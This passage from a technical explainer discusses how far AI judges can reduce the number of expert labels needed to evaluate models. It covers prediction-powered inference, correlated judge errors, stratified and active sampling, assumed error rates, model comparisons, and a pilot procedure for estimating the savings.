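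With very few human labels, the usual significance test for weighted PPI can also produce too many false positives. In simulations with 20 human ratings and 800 metric scores, it found a difference between two equally good systems in up to 12% of trials, instead of the intended 5%. The test treats the variances and the weight λ as known, although they are estimated from the same few ratings. Gao and colleagues propose a permutation test, which randomly flips the signs of the differences many times to see how large an effect chance alone produces. This test kept the false positive rate near 5% but detected real differences somewhat less often.

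## Ways to save more than half of the labels, and what each requires

A judge saves at most half of the labels if it agrees with the experts no more often than the model succeeds, and if the evaluator labels outputs at random, learns p and q from scratch for each model, and scores one model at a time. Changing any of these conditions can raise the saving.

### Judges that make different mistakes

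In a 2025 essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems announcing the book *The Emerging Science of Benchmarks*, Hardt applies the limit wherever new models are "at least as good as the judge". That condition, like the wording of the paper's abstract, is exact only for questions with two possible answers. With more possible answers, a weaker judge can save more than half of the labels.

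Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a weaker judge answers 600 of those 700 correctly and no others. Both are wrong on the remaining 300 questions. The number of labels saved depends on how often they give the same wrong answer, because the judge then marks the model's error as correct.

| Identical wrong answers (of 300) | Agreement rate | ρ² | Highest possible τ |
|---|---|---|---|
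| 0 | 90% | 0.64 | 2.80 |
| 100 | 80% | 0.27 | 1.38 |
| 180 | 72% | 0.08 | 1.09 |
| 300 | 60% | 0.05 | 1.05 |

With no identical errors, the weaker judge saves 64% of the labels. The theorem's condition holds only in the last row, but τ drops below 2, meaning the judge saves less than half of the labels, once 35 of the 300 wrong answers match. If two models chose at random among three wrong options, about 100 would match.

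Real models' errors coincide more often than that on some tests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models, which agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks. That corresponds to the third row. Kohli gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and treated the majority view of 100 people as correct. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Models that are wrong on the same question can still give different answers. That can't happen when there are only two possible answers, and on a dataset of this kind that Kohli also tested, the average correlation was 0.33.

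Adding judges therefore helps little. By a standard formula for correlated measurements, Kohli's nine judges carried as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar judges could carry more than about 2.6. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of the questions, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. The limit also applies to a panel's verdict, using the panel's agreement rate instead of a single judge's.

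Theorem 6 does not cover models that succeed less than half the time, and such low success rates are common on new and difficult tests. Swapping the roles of success and failure extends the theorem to these models, provided the agreement rate is between 50% and the model's failure rate. The agreement rate can easily exceed that range. If a model gets 300 of 1,000 questions right, and a judge gets 250 of those right and never gives the same wrong answer as the model, the agreement rate is 95% and τ is 4.5. Weaker judges are thus promising for hard questions with many possible answers, such as numerical problems. The advantage is fragile, though. If the judge gives the same wrong answer on 70 of the model's 700 failures, τ falls to about 2.1.

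### Tasks that are easier to judge than to do

A judge may also agree with the experts more often because grading is easier than the task. For example, it can run a program against tests without being able to write the program. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, with ε at most 1, then τ under PPI is at most 2/ε. If the judge makes a fifth as many mistakes as the model, PPI could in principle need as few as a tenth of the labels.

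When a judge makes far fewer mistakes than the model, τ is closer to 1/ε than to the ceiling of 2/ε. For example, if a model is right on 90% of its outputs and the judge is wrong about 2% of them, ε is 0.2 and the ceiling is 10. Calculating τ from ρ² gives a value between 4.6 and 5.4, depending on the direction of the judge's errors. To save nine labels in ten on a model that is 95% accurate, the judge could err on only about 0.5% of outputs, and this requirement becomes stricter as models improve.

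AI judges would save far fewer labels on open-ended research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. It used 92 pairs in which an experienced researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale and reported strong confidence. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. If the first and second proposals are equally likely to be better and the judge picks each equally often, 60% agreement means a ρ² of 0.04, so the judge would save about 4% of the expert labels.

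Baig and colleagues estimate that a human researcher would match 77% of the preferences. They drew each proposal's score at random from other researchers who had rated it, so different people could score the two proposals in a pair. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, that researcher matched 83% of the preferences. By the same calculation, a second researcher's opinion would save only 29 to 44% of the labels at these match rates. The benchmark leaves out close calls, so a judge would probably do worse on an ordinary set of proposals.

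Fable 5's agreement was higher, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each one answered it. This error may be correctable, but even 69% agreement would save only about 14% of the labels.

### Choosing which outputs to label

Theorem 5 assumes that experts label a random sample, but an evaluator who already has judge scores can use them to choose which outputs to label. In stratified sampling, the evaluator groups outputs with similar judge scores, has experts label a random sample from each group, and weights each group's average label by the group's size.

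If every group gets labels in proportion to its size, a pass-or-fail judge saves no more labels than it does with PPI. Both methods remove the variation between the passed and failed groups, which is a share ρ² of the total. Dividing the labels unequally can save more. In the best case under Theorem 6 for a model that is 90% accurate, the judge passed 800 correct answers and failed 200 answers, half of which were correct. Random labelling gave a τ of 1.8. An evaluator who knew that every passed answer was correct could use all the labels on the failed group, which would raise τ to 9.

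It is difficult to know that every answer the judge passes is right. If the judge instead passes 50 wrong answers and fails 50 right ones, the best possible division of labels raises τ only from 1.25 to 1.37. An evaluator who wrongly trusts the passed group and leaves it unlabelled will never find the 50 wrong answers in it.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, 2026) measured these effects on data that people had already labelled in full. They hid the labels, revealed a quarter of them according to each method, and compared the resulting estimates with the average of all the labels. Three of the datasets contained human preferences between chatbot replies, with Mistral and Qwen models as judges. The fourth, AttributedQA, recorded whether the evidence cited by 19 question-answering systems supported their answers, and included scores from an automatic checker.

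Dividing the outputs into ten groups by judge score, and labelling outputs from each group in proportion to its size, reduced the average squared error by a factor of 1.07 to 1.62 on the preference data. This factor, the counterpart of τ, exceeded 2 for at least ten of the 19 systems on AttributedQA and reached 2.96 for one. Checking whether a passage supports an answer is easier than finding the passage and the answer, so these savings fit the earlier argument about tasks that are easy to judge.

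Liu and colleagues then added a PPI-style correction within the ten groups. Even with the best possible weights, which an evaluator wouldn't know, the correction reduced the squared error by only a further 1.00 to 5.27%. Stratification had already used most of the information in the judge scores, so an evaluator can't add the savings of the two methods.

Unequal labelling had larger and less predictable effects. When Liu and colleagues gave more labels to groups where the judge's scores suggested uncertainty, the squared error fell for 13 of the 19 AttributedQA systems, by almost half in the best case. In the worst case, it rose by 72%. For that system, the judge rated the answers in its top group as almost certainly supported, so the method cut that group's labels from 25 to 5. But people found only 77% of those answers supported.

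A small first round of labels can show where the judge is overconfident. Liu and colleagues spent about a fifth of the budget on this round and used the results to set quotas for the remaining labels. On AttributedQA, these quotas did worse for all 19 systems than quotas based on judge scores alone. Averaging the two sets of quotas did better for 17 systems, but the usual 95% confidence intervals then contained the true value only 88 to 94% of the time. On the preference data, the averaged quotas helped in one of eight cases.

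Active sampling goes further and chooses individual outputs, usually those on which the judge is least certain. The results are similar. RobustASI, a recent method, beat a version of itself that samples uniformly for 18 of the 19 systems, but it beat plain proportional stratification for only four. In *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, Sfyraki and Wang (2026) compared a rule guided by uncertainty with one that ignored it, using three real datasets and a synthetic one. The rule that ignored uncertainty gave confidence intervals that were about as wide, and often slightly narrower.

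### Assuming the judge's error rates

Evaluators can save the most labels when they already know p and q. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, prove that with known error rates, each judge score is worth ρ² of an expert label in large samples. The possible saving therefore has no ceiling. In the earlier example with a ρ² of 0.36, 10,000 judge scores would be worth 3,600 labels. Adding 200 real labels would give the precision of 3,800 labels, compared with 309 when the evaluator has to estimate p and q.

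But if the assumed rates are wrong, the estimate is biased, and more judge scores don't reduce the bias. Suppose the evaluator assumes p = 0.95 and q = 0.6, but the judge catches only half of the new model's failures, so q is 0.5. The average judge score is then 86%, from which the evaluator estimates a score of 83.6% when the true score is 80%. The error of 3.6 points is more than five times the standard error that 3,800 labels would give. A mistake of the same size in p would cause four times as large an error, because successes are four times as common as failures.

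An evaluator could take the rates from older models, but newer models may make subtler mistakes that the judge misses. Shen and colleagues avoid this problem by using the labelled sample for the current model. They find a plausible range for each rate, then restrict the estimate to those ranges. This reduced the squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as weighted PPI. Applying it separately to groups of outputs with similar judge confidence reduced the error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. The two main experiments don't test the evaluation frontier, because the judge was far larger than the model it graded (for example, Llama 3.3 70B judging Alpaca-7B).

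Research on shortening benchmarks gives more direct evidence that patterns from older models don't hold for better ones. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. The aim was to predict a model's score on a whole benchmark from its answers to 50 questions, using other models' full results as a guide. This saves computing time rather than expert labels, but it relies on the same kind of assumption. When the new models resembled the known ones, a simple regression reduced the average error by 37% compared with averaging the 50 answers. When the new models were better than all the known ones, no earlier method consistently beat the plain average. A more general form of PPI, which corrects its predictions using the new model's own answers, still did, but its gains were modest.

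### Comparing models instead of scoring them

Many evaluators mainly want to know which model is better. Hardt notes in an essay that model rankings tend to replicate from one dataset to another while absolute scores don't, and he calls rankings the main scientific product of benchmarks. The theorems of Dorner and colleagues concern the score of one model, so they don't limit how many labels an evaluator can save when estimating the difference between two models' scores.

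Much of that saving is possible without a judge. Detecting a gap between true scores of 80% and 82% took about 3,000 labels per model when each model answered separate questions. If both models answer the same questions, and exactly one of them is right on 10% of these, about 960 questions are enough, because questions that both get right or both get wrong add nothing to the difference. If the answers are short, an expert can also skip every question on which the models give identical answers, since their true scores must be equal. If the answers differ on 15% of the questions, the expert has about 140 to check.

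Judge scores can reduce the noise further. Dorner and colleagues derive the pair of weights, one for each model, that gives the most precise estimate of the difference between the two models' scores. But the best weights for a model change with its opponent, so the model gets a different estimated score in each comparison. The comparisons may then contradict one another, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. The translation data of Gao and colleagues, which concern such differences between models, suggest that the extra saving can be small.

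More precise scores don't guarantee a better ranking either. On AttributedQA, quotas based on judge uncertainty lowered the error in most systems' scores. But with 100 labels per system, Liu and colleagues picked the wrong winner in 14.2% of trials using these quotas, compared with 10.1% using proportional quotas.

Public leaderboards also choose which models to compare as votes come in. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the top model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard could statistically have ranked anywhere from 1st to 29th. The paper extends PPI to leaderboards that choose comparisons this way, and in simulations its method cut evaluation costs by up to 53%. Part of that saving comes from favouring comparisons between models that are cheaper to run, so 53% isn't the share of labels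 saved. The paper also proves that with an imperfect judge, the leaderboard must keep choosing some comparisons at random for its estimates to stay reliable.

### Working out the saving in advance

An evaluator doesn't need to know whether the conditions of Theorem 6 hold, because a small pilot can measure ρ² directly:

1. Draw about 100 of the new model's outputs at random and obtain an expert label and a judge score for each.
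2. Calculate ρ² from these pairs, along with n₀, the number of labels that the desired precision would require without a judge. For a standard error e, n₀ is b(1 − b)/e².
3. With N further outputs that have only judge scores, find the n that satisfies n = n₀ × (1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)). Starting from n = n₀(1 − ρ²) and applying the formula two or three times is enough.

For a model with a true score near 80%, a margin of error of 2.5 points takes about 1,000 labels without a judge. If ρ² is 0.4 and there are 20,000 judge scores, the formula's starting value is 600 and it settles at about 612. The judge therefore saves about 388 labels. The 100 pilot labels count towards the 612.

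A pilot of 100 labels gives only a rough estimate of ρ². An estimate of 0.4 is compatible with true values from about 0.25 to 0.54, which correspond to totals of about 760 and 470 labels, so the total is worth recalculating as more labels arrive. The same procedure works for comparing two models, using the differences between their scores. For the remaining labels, Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling within groups of similar judge scores and a weighted average of the human labels, which requires no estimate of λ.
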